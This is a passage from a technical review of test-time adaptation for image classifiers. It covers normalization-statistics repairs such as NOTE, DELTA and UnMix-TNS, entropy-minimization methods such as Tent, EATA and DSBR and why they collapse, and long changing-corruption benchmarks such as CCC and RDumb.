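For each channel, the layer computes the image's own mean $\tilde\mu$ over the $L$ positions of the grid. If those values were independent draws from the stored distribution, with mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$, then $\tilde\mu$ would typically differ from $\bar\mu$ by about $s=\bar\sigma/\sqrt{L}$. The layer ignores differences of up to $4s$ and corrects only the excess:

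$$\mu=\begin{cases}\tilde\mu-4s & \text{if } \tilde\mu-\bar\mu>4s\\ \tilde\mu+4s & \text{if } \tilde\mu-\bar\mu<-4s\\ \bar\mu & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It treats the variance the same way. With an 8 × 8 grid, a stored mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, $s$ is 0.125 and the margin is 0.5. An image with a mean of 0.3 is within the margin and gets no correction, while one with a mean of 3 is normalized with a mean of 2.5, which removes most of its shift.

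NOTE also updates the stored statistics, using a memory of 64 test images that it keeps balanced by predicted class:

1. It adds every image until the memory is full.
2. After that, an image from a less common predicted class replaces a random image from the class with the most images in memory.
3. If the new image itself belongs to the most common class, it may replace an image of that class, with a probability that falls as more such images arrive.

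After every 64 test images, NOTE moves the stored statistics slightly towards those of the images in its memory. It also adjusts the affine parameters by minimizing entropy on the same images.

On class-ordered CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 scored 57.7% without adaptation, 26.6% with batch statistics and 78.9% with NOTE. NOTE's new layer alone reached 75.4%, and its memory alone, with ordinary batch normalization, reached 72.5%. Balancing the memory by prediction was not essential on this dataset, since the layer scored 79.5% with a memory that sampled images evenly over time. But on CIFAR-100-C, the balanced memory was better by 1.2 points.

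NOTE relies on large deviations coming from corruption and small ones from the content of the image, and on predictions being good enough to balance the memory. Gong and colleagues trained their networks with the new layer in place, so NOTE cannot simply be added to a finished network. This may be why the layer lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 33.8% when Tomar and colleagues tested it on DomainNet-126, a set of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art.

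### DELTA: running statistics and class weights

DELTA works with ordinary pre-trained networks. It replaces the statistics of the current batch with a running average over test batches,

$$\mu_{\text{run}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\mu_{\text{run}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

and does the same for the standard deviation. With $\alpha=0.95$, the average reflects roughly the last 20 batches. In one test on class-ordered CIFAR-100-C, this change alone raised the accuracy of re-estimation from 27.3% to 63.5%. On a shuffled stream the accuracy was 64.8%, so the running average removed nearly all of the effect of the order.

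Running averages cause trouble when the method also adjusts the affine parameters. The gradient treats the averages as constants, so it ignores how normalization would respond to the update, the same problem that made Ioffe and Szegedy's early models diverge. Even on a shuffled stream, adding plain running averages to Tent lowered its accuracy from 68.5% to 21.8%. DELTA therefore normalizes with the batch statistics first and then converts the result:

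$$\frac{x-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}\,r+d,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_{\text{batch}}-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}} .$$

The output equals $(x-\mu_{\text{run}})/\sigma_{\text{run}}$, but backpropagation treats only $r$ and $d$ as constants, so the gradient still passes through the batch statistics. With this version, Tent scored 68.8% on the shuffled stream and 64.1% on the class-ordered one.

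The second part of DELTA reweights the images used for entropy minimization. It keeps a running average of the predicted class probabilities and weights each image by the inverse of the average for its predicted class. If the averages are 0.4 for dogs and 0.1 for cats, an image predicted to be a dog counts a quarter as much as one predicted to be a cat. This prevents frequently predicted classes from dominating the updates.

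The running statistics matter far more when the data are ordered by class. On a moderately class-ordered CIFAR-100-C, Tent scored 49.7%. Adding class weights alone raised this to 50.6%, while adding both class weights and running statistics raised it to 68.5%.

DELTA relies on its running average covering a representative mix of classes, so $\alpha$ has to suit how long each class lasts. Zhao and colleagues used 0.95 on the benchmarks but 0.999 on video. A higher $\alpha$ gives the average a longer memory, but also makes it respond more slowly when the corruption changes.

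A strong, lasting imbalance is still a problem. In the two-class example, the running mean would settle at −1.5, the value that causes the damage. The class weights can't correct this because they affect only the parameter updates.

### UnMix-TNS: several sets of statistics

Tomar and colleagues address class order by storing several sets of statistics in each layer, usually 16. The sets start at random offsets around the training statistics, chosen so that together they have about the same mean and variance as the training data. For each test image, the layer then takes four steps:

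1. It computes the image's own mean and variance in every channel.
2. It compares the image's means with those of each set and assigns the image mostly to the most similar sets.
3. It blends the image's statistics into those sets, pools all 16 with equal weight, and normalizes the image with the result.
4. It moves each stored set towards the images assigned to it.

A long run of dog images mainly changes the sets of statistics that resemble those of dog images. The other sets keep their values and still count equally in the pooled mean, so the dog images can't dominate the statistics as they would in a batch or a short running average.

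The gains on class-ordered benchmarks vary widely, as these accuracies show:

| Dataset | No adaptation | Re-estimated | UnMix-TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 24.0% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.5% | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 16.8% | 29.4% |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 54.5% |

On DomainNet-126, the method only prevents the loss. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 94.8% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.9% to 74.6% on CIFAR-100. When class-ordered batches also mix corruptions, the method is slightly more accurate than no adaptation on CIFAR-10-C but less accurate on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C.

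The method assumes that similarity between image statistics separates the stream into useful groups, and that each group appears often enough to keep its set up to date. When the corruption changes, the sets for classes that have not yet reappeared may still hold old values. The number of sets must also be chosen without test labels. Tomar and colleagues used 16 for streams with one corruption at a time, 128 for mixed corruptions and 256 for video. They also found that the deepest layers did better with their original training statistics, which agrees with Burns and Steinhardt's layer tests.

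### Video and sensor data in their natural order

The benchmarks above create class order artificially. The next table shows accuracy on data kept in its recorded order. The YouTube frames have no added corruption, while the other three video sets have artificial rain, snow or noise. The two sensor sets record people's activities, and their shift comes from testing on new people.

| Data | Repair | No adaptation | Re-estimated | With the repair |
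|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube frames | DELTA with Tent | 74.0% | 51.4% | 75.7% |
| Driving scenes (KITTI) | NOTE | 87.7% | 64.6% | 89.1% |
| Video (ImageNet-VID-C) | UnMix-TNS | 29.6% | 8.0% | 31.4% |
| Video (LaSOT-C) | UnMix-TNS | 18.3% | 3.2% | 18.9% |
| Movement sensors (HARTH) | NOTE | 37.4% | 31.4% | 49.0% |
| Phone sensors (ExtraSensory) | NOTE | 49.8% | 44.0% | 54.6% |

Re-estimation lowers accuracy on all six datasets. The repairs remove that loss, but on the four video sets they beat the unadapted network by less than two points. The gain on the driving scenes is smaller than the variation between runs. NOTE gains more on the sensor data, though part of that may come from training with a different layer. The case for adapting at all on video is therefore much weaker than the benchmark gains suggest.

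### Channel-selective normalization

Vianna and colleagues' method is the only one of the four designed mainly for batches with unknown class frequencies, whatever the cause. It re-estimates the statistics only in channels that are not very sensitive to class.

Before deployment, the method runs labelled training images through the network one class at a time. In each channel, it uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far that class's statistics are from the training statistics. This gives every channel a sensitivity score for every class.

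At test time, the method first assumes that all classes are equally common and adds up each channel's scores. It keeps the training statistics in the most sensitive channels and uses batch statistics in the rest. The share of channels that keep their training statistics rises steadily with depth, from none in the first normalization layer to all of them in the last. The method then classifies the batch, uses the predictions to estimate the class frequencies, recomputes the scores with those frequencies as weights, and classifies the batch again.

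On single-class batches of clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 95.0% without adaptation and 19.9% with full re-estimation. Protecting randomly chosen channels, with more of them in deeper layers, raised accuracy from 19.9% to 73.1%. Choosing the channels by score instead gave 80.9%, and adding the second pass gave 87.0%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adapting less in deeper layers.

At severity 5, the complete method scored 63.0% with one class in the batch, 75.6% with five and 76.2% with all ten. It outperforms full re-estimation most when there are few classes, but scores about two points lower on balanced batches. It still loses eight points on clean single-class batches. At high severities, knowing the true class frequencies would improve its accuracy, which suggests that mistakes in the first round of predictions limit the second. The method also requires labelled training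 data before deployment, and its two passes took 0.89 seconds for 500 images, compared with 0.39 for re-estimation.

Vianna and colleagues report that DELTA did no better than plain re-estimation on single-class batches. However, they gave it one batch at a time, so its running average included no other batches. That isn't a fair test of DELTA on a stream, though it illustrates why DELTA needs other classes to appear.

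### Medical images

Class frequencies vary greatly between hospitals because a specialist centre sees more sick patients than a screening clinic. Vianna and colleagues studied this with a network that detects fatty liver disease in ultrasound images. They trained it on 7,529 images from a liver transplant centre, 84% of which showed fatty livers.

The first test of re-estimation used images from the same centre, so only the class mix changed. With the original mix, re-estimation made little difference (accuracy was 82.3% without it and 83.1% with it). On a batch containing only healthy livers, it lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 21.9%.

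The second test used 550 images from 55 patients at another institution, taken with a machine that the training data did not include. The table shows accuracy for different class mixes.

| Class mix | No adaptation | Re-estimated | Channel-selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected (69% fatty) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| Half fatty | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| All healthy | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
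| All fatty | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

With healthy and fatty livers in the proportions collected, plain re-estimation did best, although 55 patients are too few for a firm ranking. The channel-selective method greatly improved accuracy on healthy livers but lost 21.4 points when every liver was fatty. The unadapted network classified most livers as fatty, so it scored very well on fatty livers and badly on healthy ones, and part of the loss came from removing that bias. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how many patients are healthy and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

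More recent medical studies give little direct evidence about the four repairs. *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tests realistic changes between hospitals, using six pairs of training and test sets drawn from four public X-ray collections. It compares its own method with AdaBN, Tent and three others, including RoTTA, a method for class-ordered streams, but it tests none of the four repairs. NOTE and DELTA would need changes for this task because they rely on one predicted class per image, and a chest X-ray can show several conditions at once.

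Other recent work concerns segmentation, where a network labels each part of a scan instead of the whole image. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compares 20 methods across seven types of medical imaging and finds that several perform much worse when hospitals and devices differ greatly. This is a reason for caution about adaptation in general, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class frequencies.

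*Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025), which segments breast tumours in MRI scans from several sites, notes that large batches are often hard to obtain in medicine. It found instance normalization more stable than batch normalization. Instance normalization also keeps class imbalance between patients from skewing the statistics, because each patient's statistics are computed separately.

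## How entropy minimization adapts a model, and why it can collapse

Entropy minimization uses the network's predictions as a training signal, whereas re-estimating the statistics does not use them at all. Most continual adaptation methods still build on entropy minimization, according to Maharana and colleagues.

### The entropy of a prediction

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ it is

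$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k ,$$

with the natural logarithm. Suppose a network chooses between cat, dog and horse. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for an even split. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0.

Entropy can be calculated without labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues chose to minimize it in *Tent* (2020) because entropy and error tend to be correlated. On CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the loss.

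The network computes its probabilities from one raw score per class, called a logit. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k\,(\log p_k+H),$$

so a small step that lowers the entropy raises the logit of every class with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. In the first example $e^{-H}$ is 0.36, so the step raises the logit for cat and lowers the other two. It does the same if the picture shows a dog.

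### Tent's loop

Tent adapts a trained network in this order:

1. It discards the training statistics and freezes every parameter except the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
2. It runs a batch of test images through the network, normalizing each layer with batch statistics.
3. It outputs the predictions for that batch.
4. It computes the average entropy of those predictions.
5. It takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower that average.
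6. It carries the new values over to the next batch and returns to step 2.

In its online form, Tent classifies each batch before updating the parameters, so its predictions for the first batch are exactly those that re-estimation alone would give. Only later batches benefit from the gradient steps. Tent also has an offline form, which updates the parameters over the whole test set before classifying it.

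Wang and colleagues updated only the affine parameters, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The network's weights are the only remaining record of the training data, and changing all of them based on a weak signal could destroy that record. In their tests, updating every parameter never improved on the unadapted network. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but accuracy fell with further steps.

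### Why a constant prediction also minimizes entropy

A network's predictions have zero entropy whenever it is completely certain of them, even if they are wrong. Suppose two networks classify 100 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. The first gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9 every time and is right on 90 pictures, so its average entropy is 0.33. The second answers "cat" with complete certainty every time, so its average entropy is 0, but it is right on only 50.

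Changing the affine parameters alone can produce such a network. If every $\gamma$ fell to zero, each normalization layer would output $\beta$ whatever the image, and all images would get the same prediction. Wang and colleagues noted that optimizing a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the top class. To guard against this, they optimized shared parameters over a whole batch. This makes it harder to push each image separately towards its own top class, but the network can still learn to give every image in the batch the same prediction.

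*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the predictions. One is to enlarge all the logits. For example, tripling logits of 2, 1 and 0 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.21. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the network becomes overconfident. The other shortcut is to move all predictions towards one dominant class, which leads to collapse.

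*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) proves a bound that links low entropy to collapse when a batch is biased. If every image in the batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average entropy. An average entropy of 0.5 therefore means an average probability of at least 61% for that class, and 0.1 means at least 90%. The networks studied match images with text, but the bound holds for any classifier. Although a shuffled batch rarely has one top class throughout, corruption makes the features of different images more alike in these networks, which pushes their predictions toward the same class.

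One remedy is to reward varied predictions across the batch as well as confidence on each image. Kang and Guo subtract the average entropy from the entropy of the average prediction and maximize the difference. For the cats and dogs, a network that is certain and always right scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the constant network scores 0. But if all the predictions in a batch are already alike, the score is close to zero whichever class is predicted, so it can't guide the network out of collapse. Their method therefore adds a term that pulls the average prediction towards class frequencies estimated from the first few batches. The method had the best accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of network and benchmark.

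Entropy can be a poor guide to accuracy even when the network hasn't collapsed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO, a successor to Tent, on severe zoom blur. The runs differed only in their random seed. One ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and the other with a slightly lower entropy of 0.241 but an accuracy of only 34.6%.

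### How much of Tent's gain came from re-estimation

The table separates the effect of the new statistics from that of the parameter updates, using Wang and colleagues' published error rates. The unadapted error on ImageNet-C comes from the conference version of *Tent* (2021). The last column shows how much of the total error reduction comes from re-estimating the statistics alone.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | Re-estimated | Tent | Share from re-estimation |
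|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 82% |
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 59.5% | 49.9% | 44.0% | 62% |

Most of the improvement on all three benchmarks came from re-estimating the normalization statistics. That share is smaller on ImageNet-C, mainly because re-estimation leaves more errors there. Entropy minimization removed 17% of the errors that remained after re-estimation on CIFAR-10-C and 12% on each of the other two benchmarks.

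The affine update depends on the new statistics. When Wang and colleagues updated the affine parameters without them, errors increased and were sometimes no lower than with re-estimation alone. The CIFAR results come from offline adaptation. The ImageNet-C result comes from online adaptation, and adapting offline lowered that error further, to 42.3%.

These were strong results in 2020. On ImageNet-C, Tent beat the best specially trained network in the comparison, which combined adversarial noise with stylized training images and had an error of 47.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, it also beat methods that trained on labelled source images and unlabelled test images together, the best of which had an error of 16.7%.

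Wang and colleagues tested whether the updates also help on images that weren't used to make them. They adapted a network on corrupted training images from CIFAR-100 and tested it on the usual corrupted test images. The error fell from 37.3% to 34.2%, so the updates also helped on new images with the same corruption. They also compared how the two methods change the features of noisy images. Re-estimating the normalization statistics moved these features closer to those of clean images, while entropy minimization with Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a network adapted with the true labels.

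Tent did not help with every shift. It reduced the error of a network trained on photographed house numbers (SVHN) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST) from 18.2% to 10.0%, but raised the error of a network trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also did not improve results on ImageNet-V2, where re-estimation had nothing to correct either.

### Clustering first, then drift

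The usual explanation for Tent's success is that confident predictions are mostly right, so reinforcing them teaches the network correct information. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing the images the network classified correctly.

They split the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 into one set for adaptation and one for testing. From the adaptation set, they removed the roughly 45% of images that the network initially classified correctly. Tent then adapted the network for up to 1,000 steps on the remaining, misclassified images. Accuracy on the test set still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they removed no images. When they removed every image whose correct class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

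New statistics alone probably don't explain these gains. An unadapted ResNet-50 is only about 28% accurate on this corruption, so a network that starts at 45% is probably using batch statistics already. Correct initial predictions therefore help, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on them, probably because all images share the affine parameters. A change that sharpens the features of misclassified images can then improve the features of other images too.

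Press and colleagues then followed the network's features over 50,000 steps, on ImageNet-C and two similar collections. They grouped the features into clusters and measured two things:

- how tight and well separated the clusters were
- how far the cluster centres lay from the average features of each class in clean ImageNet images

To keep the clusters easy to interpret, they used 16 broad classes that cover about a fifth of the images.

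The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. In the first phase they stayed close to the clean class averages, and accuracy rose more where they tightened more (correlation 0.70). In the second phase they kept tightening but moved away from those averages, and accuracy fell more where they moved further (correlation −0.79). The classifier's last layer is fixed and was trained on the clean features, so tightening does little to improve accuracy when the clusters are far from the clean averages.

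The turning point varied between datasets. One pass over 50,000 images in batches of 64 takes about 780 steps, so a benchmark that resets the network after each corruption can do so before accuracy starts to fall. Without resets, Tent can collapse on long streams.

The clustering account also gives a way to estimate accuracy without test labels. If the features already form good clusters, adaptation should change few predictions. Press and colleagues count how many of 1,000 predictions change during adaptation, giving more weight to those that were initially confident. They convert this weighted count into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted to labelled images. The estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points across 23 datasets. But the correlations between clusters and accuracy don't show what starts the drift, or why some corruptions cause collapse much sooner than others.

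### Clusters that merge before adaptation starts

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trace collapse to the network's state before the first update. A shift in the images can move the features of one class across the decision boundary into another class's cluster. The network then predicts the second class too often, which they call prediction bias. Nearby features receive similar gradients, so entropy minimization pulls the merged cluster together instead of separating it. The network assigns more images to the dominant class, and the next update starts from an even more biased state.

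They measured this on images of breast tissue from five hospitals and on ImageNet-C. The table shows how often each class occurred and how often the network predicted it before and after entropy minimization.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
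| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The tissue network was trained on images from hospital 2. On images from hospital 5, it missed most tumours before adaptation and predicted none afterwards. The network given foggy images probably mistook fog for geyser steam, which would explain why it classified a quarter of those images as geysers before adaptation. The networks used group normalization, so errors in batch statistics did not contribute.

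Bias does not always lead to collapse. At hospital 4 the network also predicted too few tumours, and entropy minimization nearly corrected the class shares. Four examples can't show how much bias leads to collapse, but they fit the idea that initial bias grows when it is strong and may not when it is mild.

The remedy, called DSBR, weights the images much as DELTA does, so that every predicted class has the same total influence on the update. It multiplies each image's entropy by

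$$w(x)=\frac{1}{K\,\hat P_{\hat y(x)}},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\hat P_{\hat y(x)}$ is a running estimate of how often the network predicts the class it chose for this image. At hospital 5, with 85% of predictions normal and 15% tumour, the initial weights would be about 0.59 for a normal prediction and 3.33 for a tumour. Nielen and colleagues did not include DELTA in their comparison.

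The next table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, for the convolutional networks.

| Test images | No adaptation | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, five hospitals | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Tissue from four cancer types | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Mammograms | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Brain tumour MRI | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 31.4% | 32.2% | 49.7% |

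Tent's accuracy on the breast tissue images varied much more than its average suggests. For a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, it fell to about 50%, no better than chance. DSBR did not collapse on any of them. Because it differs from Tent only in how it weights the images, this is good evidence that the imbalance in predictions causes the collapse. On the brain scans, where the unadapted network was already weak, DSBR brought little improvement and was no better than Tent.

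DSBR depends on a good estimate of the predicted class frequencies, and Nielen and colleagues warn that the estimate can be poor when the classes are unbalanced or the batches very small. Even with a good estimate, the frequencies alone can't distinguish a biased network from one that correctly predicts a rare class. In a screening clinic where 2% of images show tumours, an accurate network predicts few tumours, and DSBR would give each tumour prediction about 49 times the weight of a normal one.

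### EATA: leaving out uncertain images

Another approach is to choose which images may influence the update. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, which has three parts.

EATA's first filter skips uncertain images, defined as those with an entropy above $E_0=0.4\ln K$, which is 2.76 for ImageNet and 0.92 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a prediction with confidence 0.8 and the remainder spread evenly has an entropy of 0.94, just above the threshold. Images below the threshold get a weight of $e^{E_0-H}$, so on CIFAR-10 a fully certain prediction counts about 2.5 times as much as one at the threshold.

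The second part removes redundant images. EATA keeps a running average of the predicted probabilities for the images it has used, and skips any image whose probabilities have too high a cosine similarity to that average. The third part limits forgetting by penalizing changes to the affine parameters that matter most on ordinary images. EATA needs a small set of unlabelled, uncorrupted images to find those parameters. The official code takes these images from the clean ImageNet validation set. *RDumb* (2023) objects that a test-time method should not have access to the training distribution.

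On ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaging the published results over the 15 corruptions gives an error of 82.0% without adaptation, 66.5% with re-estimation, 57.4% with Tent and 52.2% with EATA. EATA used only about half of the images for its updates. Tests on Gaussian noise at the same severity show what the two filters contribute:

| Images used for updates | Error | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| All (Tent) | 71.6% | 50,000 |
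| Without uncertain images | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| Without uncertain or redundant images | 65.0% | 19,121 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from leaving out uncertain images, while the redundancy filter mostly saves computation.

This seems to conflict with Press and colleagues, who found that Tent hardly needs the images it classifies correctly and reported similar results when they removed images by entropy. Severity may explain part of the difference. They used noise at severity 3, where the entropy filter lowered Tent's error by 2.3 points, from 45.3% to 43.0%. At severity 5 it lowered the error by 5.9 points. Uncertain predictions may do much more harm when they make up most of the batch than when they are a minority.

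Filtering matters more when a batch mixes corruptions. On a shuffled stream of all 15 corruption types at severity 5, Niu and colleagues measured 18.0% accuracy without adaptation, 2.3% with Tent and 26.6% with EATA. So Tent's updates can make a network collapse on mixed data, in addition to any harm from the pooled statistics.

Chen and colleagues object that filtering does not eliminate the constant solution, because a confident wrong prediction passes the entropy test. EATA's redundancy filter offers some protection, because once most predictions are "geyser", another "geyser" prediction closely matches the running average and EATA skips it. This protection depends on the similarity threshold, which has to suit the number of classes.

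### When each method helps, harms or does nothing

In their replication, Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent and EATA on the same 75 CIFAR-10-C conditions as re-estimation. The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points relative to the unadapted network.

| Method | Average change | Conditions made worse | Brightness, severity 1 | Impulse noise, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation | +12.17 | 7 | −0.79 | +36.65 |
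| Tent | +13.29 | 6 | −1.14 | +39.88 |
| EATA | +12.25 | 7 | −0.89 | +36.88 |

Tent's advantage over re-estimation grew steadily with severity, from 0.5 points at severity 1 to 1.9 at severity 5. Adaptation made some mild conditions worse, and Tent did the most damage in these, where the gradient step had few errors to correct but could still introduce new ones.

Guha Majumdar and Saha caution against ranking the three methods because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap. But those intervals mostly reflect how much the corruptions differ from one another. All three methods were run on the same images, so a test of the paired differences between them would be more informative, and the study does not include one.

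EATA appeared to do almost nothing beyond re-estimation, with accuracy differing by an average of only 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filters held back most of the adaptation. This is probably because they used a similarity threshold of 0.05 and a penalty weight of 2,000, which Niu and colleagues chose for ImageNet. The original values for CIFAR-10 were 0.4 and 1.

With ten classes, the threshold of 0.05 excludes nearly every image. If the running average is spread evenly over $K$ classes, every prediction has a cosine similarity to it of at least $1/\sqrt K$. That minimum is 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so confident predictions pass, but it is 0.32 for CIFAR-10. With the original settings, Niu and colleagues used about 8,150 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images, and EATA had a slightly lower error than Tent (19.7% compared with 20.2%). The result therefore reflects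 the copying of settings between datasets more than the method itself.

Unlike re-estimation, Tent did not keep improving with larger batches. Over six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, its accuracy rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 images to 85.1% with 128, then fell to 84.8% with 512. Larger batches also mean fewer gradient steps: for 10,000 images, Tent takes 313 steps with batches of 32 but only 20 with batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that this may explain why accuracy stopped improving, but they did not vary the number of steps separately.

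## Long, changing and class-ordered test streams

Most of the results for Tent and EATA so far come from networks that were reset before each corruption. A deployed network receives no signal when the weather changes from fog to rain, so it keeps all its earlier updates and continues adapting from them.

Re-estimating the statistics on each batch copes well with changing corruptions because it uses no information from earlier batches. Accuracy suffers only on batches that span a change, since they pool images from two corruptions. With 15 corruptions of 5,000 images each and batches of 64, that is at most 14 of about 1,170 batches. A running average such as DELTA's still includes statistics from earlier batches, so it lags for some time after a change.

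Errors in entropy minimization carry over from one update to the next, because each update starts from the parameters left by the previous one. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a ResNet-50 through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, once and then 20 times in a row. Re-estimation reached 31.4% accuracy both times. Tent reached 37.3% on the single pass but averaged 11.1% over the 20 passes, below the unadapted network's 18.0%.

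### How the Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark works

The usual long test on ImageNet used to be a single stream of 750,000 images, made by joining the 15 corruptions at severity 5. *RDumb* identifies three problems with it. The stream is too short to expose slow failures, its difficulty jumps from one corruption to the next, and every change is abrupt, whereas dusk falls and dust builds up gradually. The paper's replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to each image and fades one out while the other fades in:

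1. It divides the severity scale into steps of 0.25, from 0 to 5.
2. It measures how accurate an unadapted ResNet-50 is on 5,000 photos for every combination of two corruptions and two severities, which took more than 463 million corrupted images.
3. It starts with one corruption at a severity that gives a chosen target accuracy.
4. It then either lowers the first corruption by one step or raises the second by one, whichever keeps the accuracy closer to the target, until only the second is left. The second then fades into a third, and so on.
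5. At each step it draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 ImageNet validation photos, crops and flips them at random, and corrupts them.

The target accuracies are 34% (easy), 17% (medium) and 2% (hard). Each difficulty level is run at three speeds, with three orders of corruptions per speed, for a total of 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. The table shows average accuracy over whole runs for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64. CoTTA, a 2022 method for changing streams, trains the network to match the predictions of a slowly moving average of itself. ETA is EATA without the penalty on changing important parameters.

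| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Three other methods that update parameters, not shown in the table, also scored below the unadapted network at every level of CCC. EATA was the only earlier method of this kind to stay above it at every level, but it did not do so with every network. With a vision transformer on the medium level, it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for no adaptation. Re-estimation, the simplest method in the table, never fell below the unadapted network.

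Some of these failures did not show up on the shorter stream, the joined ImageNet-C. ETA looked better than EATA there, but its predictions were nearly always wrong on the medium level of CCC.

### Resetting the network every 1,000 batches

RDumb, the method the paper is named after, runs ETA and restores the original parameters after every 1,000 updates. It beat EATA in every column of the table. With the vision transformer on the medium level, it scored 50.2%, almost 12 points more than EATA. Even with resets, adaptation can lower the score. With a Swin transformer on the hard level, RDumb scored 8.0%, compared with 9.3% for the unadapted network.

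Periodic resetting works because ETA gains accuracy faster than it later loses it. On the four held-out corruption types, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or roughly 200 updates, and then declined slowly. A network that resets every 1,000 updates is therefore near its peak accuracy most of the time. The exact interval matters little as long as it is not too short. On a stream made from the held-out types, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

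EATA's penalty limits the damage differently, by always holding the parameters near their original values. This also slows useful adaptation, which probably explains why ETA was two points ahead of EATA on the joined stream.

Resetting only when something goes wrong would be better than resetting on a fixed schedule, but it requires a warning sign. *RDumb* examines one candidate, the size of the weights. In a simplified network with one normalization layer and one linear layer, entropy minimization makes the weights grow steadily. The weights also grew in a real network on CCC, but they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

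### What a reset assumes about the stream

Resetting at a fixed interval works only if the network adapts well within the interval and stays accurate until the next reset. With batches of 64, an interval of 1,000 updates covers 64,000 images. That suits CCC, where the photos come in random order and the corruption changes gradually. In a class-ordered stream, a few dozen batches dominated by a few classes could make the network inaccurate long before the next reset, and CCC doesn't test this.

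Resetting also assumes that the original parameters are a good place to start again. The layers still use batch statistics after a reset, so accuracy falls only to the level of re-estimation (27.9% on the medium level of CCC) rather than to that of the unadapted network (17.3%). Still, Sójka and colleagues found that RDumb's accuracy drops markedly after each reset, which they consider a serious fault in a system that must be reliable throughout.

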